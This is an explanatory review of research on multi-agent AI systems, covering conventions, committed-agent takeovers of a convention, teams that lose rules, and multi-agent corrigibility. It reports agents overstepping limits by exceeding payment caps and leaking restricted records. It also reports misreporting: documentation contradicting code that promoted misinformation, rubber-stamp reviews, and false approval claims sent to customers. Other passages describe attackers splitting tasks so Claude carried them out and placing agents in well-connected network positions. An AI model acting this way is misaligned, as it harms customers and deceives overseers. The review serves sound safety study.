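Suppose two scouts report that traffic on the north road moves at 60 km/h, the liar reports 15, and all of them report 50 for the south road. A listener that averages the reports gets 45 for the north road and wrongly goes south, but one that has noticed the liar contradicting the others before will ignore the 15 and go north. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5 still decided correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

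The second test was a *hidden profile*, a task that psychologists devised for human groups. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts given to all four agents at the start favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were divided among them.

For example, suppose all four agents know three strengths of candidate A, while candidate B has four equally important strengths, each known to a different agent. Every agent initially sees three points for A and one for B. B wins only if every agent mentions the strength it alone knows and the others take it into account. If each strength has an 80% chance of being mentioned and taken into account, all four are 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

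Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the misleading facts they shared still swayed most groups after discussion. The models could evaluate the evidence well enough, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

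Making agents more sceptical would help in the first test and hurt in the second. The lone voice that contradicts the others is a liar in one and has the decisive fact in the other. To see what a listener needs to know, suppose an agent is 80% confident in the consensus when a colleague reports a fact that would overturn it. Suppose also that the colleague would report such a fact 90% of the time if it were true, and with probability *f* if it were false. The chance that the consensus is wrong is then

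(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

This is 82% if *f* is 0.05 and 31% if *f* is 0.5. A listener that is sceptical of everybody assumes a high *f* for every source, which protects it against liars but also leads it to give too little weight to honest colleagues. A listener does better by estimating *f* separately for each source, which requires a record of how reliable that source has been.

Anthropic notes that people have reputations, courts and peer review for this purpose, and that agents have nothing equivalent yet. However, Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so a model can evidently improve at one without getting worse at the other. The single agent's near-perfect score suggests a simpler remedy for agents with a common owner, which is to collect all their facts in one place before any of them states a preference. A lying agent could still add false information.

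### How a convention forms without a leader

Some decisions, such as which side of the road to drive on, have no right answer, and agents only need to make the same choice. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how language models make such choices. The models played the *naming game*, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name, in this case a letter. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

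In the main version, 24 agents chose from ten letters, and each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a larger group, so the agents had no reason to seek agreement across the population.

At their first meeting the agents have no history, and their letters rarely match. Several letters are about equally popular for a while, until one becomes slightly more common by chance. Agents that use it match more often and keep using it, while the others keep failing to match and switch. Its lead grows, and soon everyone uses it. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by about round 15, and those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

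### A bias that single agents don't show

Some letters won far more often than others, even in groups whose members showed no preference on their first move. If the letters were interchangeable, each should have won about equally often.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After one meeting, agents almost always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched to their partner's if it hadn't. M and Q were still about equally common at that point.

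The difference appeared at the third meeting. Agents that had matched on Q and then met an agent using M switched to M 94% of the time, while agents that had matched on M and then met one using Q switched to Q 84% of the time. M therefore lost fewer users, and its share rose to 56%. From then on, agents using M matched more often, and all 40 groups ended up using M.

Llama 3 groups also chose M in all 40 runs, although single agents had leaned very slightly towards Q on their first move. Llama 2 groups chose M in 36 of 40 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose it in 26, which is weak evidence of a group bias for this pair of letters, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

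The bias probably doesn't come from the training that teaches models to follow instructions, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training developed a bias even sooner. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that interaction can amplify or override a model's own preference, or create a new one.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

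To test how stable a convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had already agreed on a letter and added *committed agents*, which always used the other letter. An ordinary agent that meets a committed one fails to match and may try the other letter next. If there are few committed agents, the ordinary agent soon returns to the old letter. Above some threshold of committed agents, enough agents try the other letter at the same time to match one another, and the whole group switches to it.

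The threshold varied greatly between models and between letters:

| Model | Share of committed agents that overturned M | Share that overturned Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

A convention that the group favours is harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started by agreeing on Q abandoned it even without any committed agents. Claude's equal thresholds fit its weaker preference and are close to the 25% that an earlier experiment found for people. The figures for Llama 3 come from larger groups with shorter memories and only three runs per test, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

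### Whether the models recognise the game

Coordination games appear throughout the social science literature, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025) conclude in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents' behaviour could simply reflect their training data. They gave the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the software narrows an agent's options to the last name that matched, which makes later matches more likely.

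Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked responded as if it were facing a single partner. Repeating the first successful letter is a good strategy for two players, but it would hinder agreement in a large group because different pairs first succeed with different letters. They add that an agent following a remembered script would not give up a winning letter when a minority appeared.

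The reply is convincing about the group bias and the committed agents, because those results differ from model to model and nobody could have predicted them from the literature. The reply matters less for the convergence itself, which also occurs in simple simulations without any language model. If the aim is to learn about AI agents rather than people, their agreement is still relevant even if it comes from having read about coordination. The more serious worry is that they may behave differently when a real task, such as settling on a file format, doesn't look like a game with points.

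Another possible explanation is that individual agents already prefer certain symbols. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they preferred A from the first move, and their groups consistently settled on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random strings for which single agents had no initial preference, and with two other wordings of the prompt, and groups still developed preferences. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which studies the game on networks of 16 agents, also checks first-round choices for initial preferences. The strength of the group bias still depends on the labels. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but chose F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

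### Larger groups and uneven networks

Large groups of agents can be as easy to sway as small ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how strongly agents follow a majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, agents followed the majority about as strongly or slightly more strongly, and their own leanings tended to matter less.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with up to 100,000 agents. Calling a live model that many times would have cost too much, so they used recorded probabilities of each model's answer to every possible history. With two words and five remembered meetings, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. Earlier work had found that such records closely reproduce the behaviour of live groups. The group bias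 therefore shows in how a single agent responds to its history, and a tester could find it by trying every history, though not when agents exchange free text.

Which agents could meet sometimes determined which word a group settled on. Groups of 1,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" in 95% of runs when any agent could meet any other, but on "he" in 71% of runs when each agent had only four fixed contacts. With four fixed contacts each, groups of 100,000 settled on "he" in every run.

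The committed agents' position in the network mattered even more. In networks of 10,000 agents where a few had far more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% when they had the fewest contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they had the most contacts. An attacker who can place agents in well-connected positions therefore needs far fewer of them, and doesn't have to hack other agents or send them hidden instructions.

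## Why a team of agents can be less safe than one of its members

A team of agents can break a rule that each member would have followed alone. Suppose a company asks three agents to announce a sale by email, and its policy forbids writing to customers who have opted out. The planning agent knows the policy but tells a worker only to "export all customer addresses". The worker exports 50,000 addresses, a reviewer confirms that the file contains 50,000, and the email goes to 3,000 people who had opted out. A single agent doing the whole job would have had the policy in its context while it made the list. The failure could occur just as easily if the three agents ran on different models, so correlated errors don't explain it.

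### How a rule gets lost

Obedience to the opt-out policy doesn't compose here, because the worker and the reviewer can obey only the rules they receive.

Small omissions accumulate when a planner splits up a job. Suppose a rule applies to ten sub-tasks, and the planner includes it in the instructions for each one 90% of the time. All ten workers then receive the rule in only 35% of jobs (0.9¹⁰). A reviewer that has been given the rule and catches 80% of the omissions raises this to 82% (0.98¹⁰), but one that checks only whether the work is finished does not improve it.

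A shared limit can fail even if every agent obeys its own limit. Suppose five service agents may each pay a customer up to $15 in compensation, and the company's cap is $40 per customer. Five permitted payments can add up to $75. With *n* agents and an individual limit *L*, obeying the individual limits guarantees the cap *C* only if

n × L ≤ C

Each agent's limit would have to be $8, which would also stop an agent from paying a customer the $12 she deserved.

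Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this kind of arrangement with ten models. Five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn, and their combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often and paid more when they were under stronger pressure to meet performance targets. Both carelessness and the agents' narrow view therefore contributed to the failure.

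In another of their workflows, one agent passed a person's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone who had no right to it. The specialist had a way to check what the person asking was allowed to see, but never used it for that purpose. Ma and colleagues built each workflow to make a particular failure possible, so these rates don't estimate how often companies will encounter such failures.

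Attackers can also divide a task on purpose. Anderson describes how the attackers known as GTG-1002 had Claude break their work into harmless-looking pieces, which other copies of Claude then carried out.

### Twelve tasks for one agent or a team

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of teams with single agents. It covers 12 tasks, ten for a simulated consultancy and two for a software team. In the main experiment, no one told the agents to misbehave, but in each task they could get better business results by acting unethically.

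The consultancy tasks were client requests modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. One client was a bank whose most profitable borrowers included poorer households and minority communities that kept extending their loans. The team had managers, specialists and interns, who exchanged emails over many rounds until a communication director wrote the proposal. For comparison, a single agent received a list of the same kinds of roles and simulated the deliberations itself.

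In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, which had to approve one another's changes. One task was to build a program that recommends news articles, using data in which false articles attracted more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

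Language models gave each proposal one grade from 1 to 7 for business value and another for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. The experimenters scored the software tasks without a model judge, by running the finished programs and counting views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases. Each consultancy task had 15 runs per condition and each software task had 50.

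With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In one run of the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans, scoring 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed looking for customers in postal areas with household incomes below $45,000 and offering refinancing to borrowers about to pay off their loans. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

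Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics. Part of this gap came from refusals, which scored close to the maximum and which single agents gave more often. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, with single agents averaging 5.75 and teams therefore about 3.5. Even the 2.27-point gap may be too large, because if single agents mostly refused the worst requests, their remaining proposals answered milder requests than the teams' proposals did.

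### Why colleagues didn't correct the mistake

In the transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, often ignored their emails. Some then left the objectors off later emails. This can reduce the benefit of having more agents who might object.

Even when colleagues listened, they tended to accommodate both sides. After objections to the bank's plan, the team added a system for documenting the business reasons for it in case regulators asked, which made the plan easier to defend but no fairer.

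The news task produced a plainer breakdown. One agent wrote documentation stating that the program would minimise misinformation. Another wrote the code that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

If the program is 80% confident in its assessment of two articles, it gives one with a misinformation score of 0.9 a priority of 0.87 and one with a score of 0.1 a priority of 0.31, so it ranks the false article higher. Of this program's 50 recommendations, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent's program.

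This looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to mislead readers. The formula would make sense in a tool that lists suspicious articles for a moderator, and the coding agent may have thought it was building one. Shen and colleagues accept that ordinary failures of competence can cause alignment failures. Readers would receive the same articles whether the agent misunderstood the task or meant to mislead them, but if it misunderstood, better ethical training wouldn't necessarily fix the code.

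The software team's reviewers did little to help. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. One agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may make matters worse, because each agent assumes that ethics is someone else's responsibility.

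That explanation is based on reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues didn't compare teams with and without review, and they leave dedicated monitoring agents to future work. In their results, routine approval failed to close the gap, but a reviewer with the original rules and the power to stop the work might do better.

Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that specific checks can work. They repaired five workflows, for example by passing the requester's permissions along with each request. The original failures then occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, and none of the 20 runs with the permissions repair leaked anything. However, they retested with a single model set-up, and they repaired failures they had already diagnosed, so a company would first have to find out which rules its agents were losing.

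Cemri and colleagues catalogued similar breakdowns in MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of task failures that does not consider ethics. It lists 14 ways teams of agents fail, grouped under poor specification, poor coordination and poor checking of results. Two of them, ignoring another agent's input and verifying work incompletely, also appear in Shen and colleagues' transcripts.

Ma and colleagues examined 100 records from the collection behind MAST and repeatedly found that a later agent had stated as fact something an earlier agent was uncertain about. Their own sales workflow shows how this can happen. A finance manager says he is inclined to support an 18% discount, a summary leaves out that the pricing committee hasn't approved it, and the final email tells the customer that it has. In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received a wrong statement about whether the company had approved the discount or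 submitted it for approval.

### Team structure and choice of model

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different roles, hierarchies and contact lists. None of these features changed the results much. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

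The agents' instructions mattered more. In some of the 90 versions, some agents had prompts encouraging them to ignore ethics. As the share of ordinary agents rose, ethics scores rose and business scores fell. For every mixed team, some uniform team had a better combination of the two scores. These results are hard to reconcile with the position paper's claim that the pattern of interaction matters more than the quality of the model, although Shen and colleagues didn't vary the order in which agents took their turns.

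The choice of model made a large difference. The table shows how far teams scored above or below single agents, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

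With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and so did the teams' business advantage. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.21 points, so the gap remained. Even so, a team of Opus 4.5 agents did better on that task than a single Opus 4.1 agent. For a company choosing between the two models, upgrading would have mattered more than avoiding a team.

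Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, which left little room for a decline. Teams of GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, and single agents frequently scored higher on business. The gap appeared in models that behaved well alone and were competent enough to work together, so it doesn't apply to teams in general.

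### Whether the judges or the role-play explain the gap

A model that grades proposals may reward cautious wording rather than ethical plans. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them whether a team had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave proposals from single agents 0.72 and those from teams 0.38, while the model judges gave 0.85 and 0.42. The human gap is about four fifths as large as the models', so the difference is real, though the model judges may exaggerate it.

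This check is limited because each proposal had only one rater, a crowdworker rather than an ethicist. The software results are better evidence because they don't depend on a judge, although the gaps there were much smaller than in the consultancy.

The business scores seem less reliable. The rubric penalised proposals that turned to a "more generic or ethical problem" and rewarded results within three months. The same change could therefore raise a proposal's ethics score and lower its business score, so part of the trade-off is built into the grading. The rubric also gave little weight to later consequences. Countrywide, the lender on which the bank scenario was based, paid $335 million to settle discrimination claims, and an adviser that helped it avoid this would have served it well.

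The single agent also played consultants, so role-playing ruthless consultants can't by itself explain why the team behaved differently. Role-play could still contribute if a narrow job title gives an agent less reason to think about ethics than a list of several roles does. This effect of how people set up teams would matter in practice, but giving every agent a broader role might remove it.

A harder problem with the consultancy experiment is that teams exchanged emails over many rounds, whereas the single consultant imagined its colleagues, so the gap could come partly from the longer process. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' budget experiment, it had no condition that could separate the effect of a longer process from the effect of using a team. In the software tasks, the single agent got extra iterations, which makes that comparison fairer.

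### Moral judgement after a discussion

Discussion can also make agents more willing to break moral rules, even when they all see the whole problem. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful choice was on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in a group of two or three copies.

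For dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80%. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings didn't change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. People in groups pay more attention to consequences, whereas the models' answers either gave less weight to moral rules or treated strangers and familiar people more equally.

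The study shows that a developer who tested the moral judgements of one copy of a model by itself would misjudge what a group of copies would recommend. This isn't evidence that groups are less ethical, because accepting one death to prevent five isn't clearly a worse moral view. Some of the shift may also come from six rounds of further text rather than from the presence of other agents.

### Agents that would each accept correction

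*Corrigibility* is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows why an uncertain agent might be corrigible. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. Let *u* be the action's value to the person, which the agent doesn't know. If the person always chooses correctly, the three options are worth

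act: E[u]  switch off: 0  wait: E[max(u, 0)]

where E means the average over what the agent considers possible. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person would block the action in the bad case.

People make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out the exact limit when the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent waits if

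|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where a higher β means a more error-prone person. With σ = 4 and β = 2, the agent waits as long as the action's expected value lies between −4 and 4. If β rises to 4, that range shrinks to between −2 and 2.

An agent counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when every other agent is switched off. This condition resembles a safety test of one agent. The group is corrigible only if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would do worse by waiting.

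An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the difference with two nations whose agents detect a threat to undersea cables. The table shows what one agent gets from each choice, and the game is the same for the other:

| This agent's choice | Other agent acts | Other agent waits | Other agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

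If the other agent is off, an agent gets 5 by waiting for a human and 4 by acting, so each agent is corrigible on its own. If both are on and wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by acting, so both waiting is an equilibrium. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium, even though both agents would be better off if both waited.

"Incorrigible" here means that a bad equilibrium exists, not that the agents will end up there. Suppose the other agent waits with probability *q* and otherwise acts. Waiting is then worth 2 + 4q and acting 3 + q, so waiting is better whenever *q* is above one third. The agents act only if they strongly distrust each other, and a reliable way to confirm that the other is waiting would solve the problem.

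The main theorems cover a different case, in which two agents and the human all receive the same payoff. If the values of the agents' actions add up, a group is corrigible exactly when each member is. If they don't, for instance because two repairs that each work alone interfere with each other, individually corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group.

The model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously and know one another's beliefs, and the analysis mostly assumes that these beliefs follow a bell curve. The result also depends on human error, because if the person always picked the best available option, waiting would never be worse than acting or switching off in the shared-payoff game. In some games in an earlier model, from *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision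 as the supervisor becomes less reliable, the reverse of what happens with a single agent. These are proofs and calculations about idealised agents, so they show that agents that are corrigible individually can fail to be corrigible as a group, but not how often this will happen among language models.

### What a team gains

Teams can still be worth the risk when their members don't depend on one another's work. In Anthropic's bug-finding experiment, for example, an agent that missed a flaw didn't undermine the other agents' findings. The agents also reviewed one another's reports, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was new and real.

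The group found 266 flaws, while the separate agents found 21. The group found more because it searched more widely and used more computation, since both had a similar cost per flaw on the same code. The model also mattered, since a group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

Building a program together is harder because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups had no set structure, some had prescribed roles and some had a chief executive, but the structure made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace too fast for people to play.

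The models handled conflicting changes differently. Agents submit their changes as *pull requests*, which are proposals to add code to the shared version. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were added to the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files.

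Agents that keep to separate files avoid clashes, but each may then see only its own part of the program, which is how the news team's documentation came to contradict its code. A high rate of accepted changes is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the whole program. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked substantially on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted, but their games also had poor results.

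## What simulations can and cannot show about real deployments

Almost every failure described so far occurred in a situation that researchers built, often to provoke it. How much this matters depends on whether a simulation is used to support the claim that a failure is possible, that a particular feature causes it, or that it will occur at a certain rate in deployment.

### Possibility, cause and frequency

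A single simulation run can show that a failure is possible, provided the logs are reliable and a real deployment could meet the same conditions. A lack of failures shows much less, because a failure that occurs in 14% of runs still has a 5% chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

To show what caused a behavior, researchers need to compare runs that differ only in the suspected cause, with enough runs to rule out chance. Zheng and colleagues made such a comparison using agents that wrote privately, and Tran and Yu made one by forcing price cuts. Even a clean comparison can leave other explanations open. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that such simulations can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a group pattern, but not that it is necessary, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

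To estimate how often a failure will occur in use, one also has to know how often its conditions arise:

rate in use = share of cases that meet the conditions × share of those cases that fail

A simulation can estimate how often agents fail in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in deployment. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, for example, service agents exceeded the compensation cap in 47 of 60 runs, or 78%. If one customer in 100 deals with five such agents in a row, the company will overpay about 8 customers in 1,000. If only one in 10,000 does, it will overpay about 8 in 100,000. The company could learn which rate is closer from its own records, but not from more simulated runs. The 78% may also be wrong for real customers, who might ask for less money than the simulated one did.

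Most studies show only that a failure is possible, because researchers choose conditions that make it likely. Anthropic gave its programming agents contradictory tasks, and Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for ideas that spread well. Choosing such conditions saves a lot of computing, but it makes the observed rate a poor estimate of the rate in real use. Fewer studies isolate a cause, partly because doing so can require many runs. Testing every combination of five features with two settings each takes 32 versions of the experiment, or 960 runs at 30 runs per version. Evidence of how often failures occur in real use is rarest because it requires data from deployed systems.

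Ye and colleagues propose a similar scale, from exploratory claims through claims about mechanisms to policy advice, with stricter checks at each level. But advice doesn't always require knowing how often a failure occurs. If a failure could be severe and a precaution takes little money or effort, showing that the failure is possible may be reason enough to take the precaution.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

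A simulation can reproduce a group's average behaviour without reproducing how the individuals in it behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models in place of people. Each player chose one action per round for all its neighbours. For each neighbour, it earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if it defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected.

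One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a second version of each, the connections changed every round. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven network | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
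| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The agents' averages were within 10 percentage points of the human ones, and cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But in three of the four versions the agents differed from one another much less than people did. They also responded differently from people to their neighbours' earlier choices. Making 20% of the players choose at random brought some trends closer to the human data, but didn't correct the way the other agents made decisions.

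The match in averages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the grid and kept the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The other networks are a better test because they were not used to choose the model.

Differences between individuals matter when researchers use a simulation to test a remedy. Suppose two groups both cooperate 30% of the time on average, and a new rule expels anyone who defects ten times in a row. In the first group, every member cooperates at random in 30% of rounds, so each member has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of being expelled after the first ten rounds. In the second, 30% of members always cooperate and the rest never do, so the rule expels 70% of the group.

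Low variation among agents seems to be common. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues in which most of the studies that measured variation found less among agents than among people. This undermines the use of agents as stand-ins for people, but not research on the agents themselves. For example, a company that plans to deploy 600 copies of one model needs to know how similar they are.

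### The same agents under different rules

The rules of the simulated world affect both kinds of research. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, put the same agents into a small market and changed only how they traded. The most that the four buyers could pay was 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade one unit per period. The best possible outcome is three trades, which together produce a gain of

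(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

The table shows what percentage of this gain the agents achieved. Each combination of model and rules had ten separate markets of five periods:

| Trading rules | All four models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, matched centrally | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Agents arrive one by one and accept or post offers | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
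| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Random pairs bargain | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini was the best of the four models in two of these markets and by far the worst in another, so a ranking based on one set of rules would have been misleading. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14% when buyers posted them. Someone who ran only the first version might conclude that the agents favour buyers.

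Some of the difference comes from random pairing rather than the agents' behavior. When the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, a buyer who can pay 70 may meet the seller whose cost is 85, and they cannot trade. Even if every agent bid its true value or cost, the average gain would be 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. Gemini's 81% in the bargaining market is close to the best those rules allow, while Claude Sonnet's 33% reflects a real failure to make deals.

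The experiments on price collusion and shared resources show how a model behaves under a particular set of rules, and different rules could reverse the results. A company testing purchasing agents should therefore copy the rules of the market the agents will enter.

### Wording, familiar games and mixed populations

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation's design, such as using a different network, from changes to how its text presents the same design. Researchers seldom test changes to the text because they assume that equivalent texts will have equivalent effects. The 76-point effect of formatting contradicts that assumption. A company with one fixed prompt can test that prompt, but if users write their own instructions, the company would need to test a sample of prompts similar to theirs.

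A model's training data may also describe the situation being simulated. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model can reproduce events from its training data even though the researcher wants them to arise from the interaction. Barrie and Törnberg make the same objection to the naming game.

A model's recognition that a situation is artificial could bias the results in either direction. Deployment would look safer than it is if the model suspected a safety test and behaved more carefully, and more dangerous than it is if the model treated a nuclear crisis as a story that needs a climax.

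Most simulated populations run on a single model. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found markedly different levels of cooperation among nine models, but every agent in a given group used the same one. A mixed group's results can be far from the average of its models' results in single-model groups. Suppose agents running on model A each take 10 tons a month from a lake of 100 tons, and agents running on model B each take 60. Five A agents can fish indefinitely, since the remaining 50 tons double each month. Four A agents and one B agent empty the lake in the first month, even though 80% of the agents are restrained.

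### The dispute over validation

*Validation* means checking how accurately a simulation represents the real system for its intended purpose. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the literature up to March 2025 and found that researchers had largely neglected validation. Many researchers judged their simulations by whether the agents seemed believable, and even the most careful didn't adequately show that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose.

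They classify checks by whether the checks use outside evidence and whether the results depend on someone's judgement. The believability ratings in Smallville came from outside judges but were still opinions. Rerunning a simulation with different settings is objective but uses no outside evidence. The comparison with human players by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues is objective and uses outside evidence, which makes it much stronger evidence.

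Older simulations faced the same criticism, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the problem worse. Nobody can trace why a model produced a particular output, and the output varies from run to run. Models tend to portray social groups as stereotypes. They can also invent facts, so an agent may "remember" something that never happened to it.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) gives a more favourable account of the field. Of the 21 papers it examines, 18 claimed only to reproduce broad group patterns, and the three that made numerical claims about groups compared their results with real data. Twenty of the 21 tested at least some changes to prompts, models or settings. On this view, simulations are useful as long as researchers keep their claims modest, which most already do.

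This is a fair defence of what those papers claimed, though the sample came from leading AI conferences and may be better than the rest of the field. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about validation, because changing the settings can show that a result is stable but not that it is true of people. None of the 21 papers claimed that its agents varied as much as people do. As the example of expulsion shows, a simulation can also reproduce the group pattern and still be wrong about the effect of a remedy.

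The complaint about stereotypes applies only when agents stand in for people. Invented memories, which are errors when an agent simulates a person, are part of what researchers need to measure when they study AI agents themselves. Model outputs are hard to explain, so both kinds of research have trouble showing why something happened. But this does little to weaken evidence that a failure is possible, because a deployed agent would run on the same opaque model. Research on agents also needs to compare simulated agents with agents in use.

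### Six agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* describes one attempt to get closer to real use. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues used OpenClaw to set up six agents, each on its own virtual machine with email, lasting memory and the ability to run any command. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents also used Discord, a chat service, to talk to their owners and to one another. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

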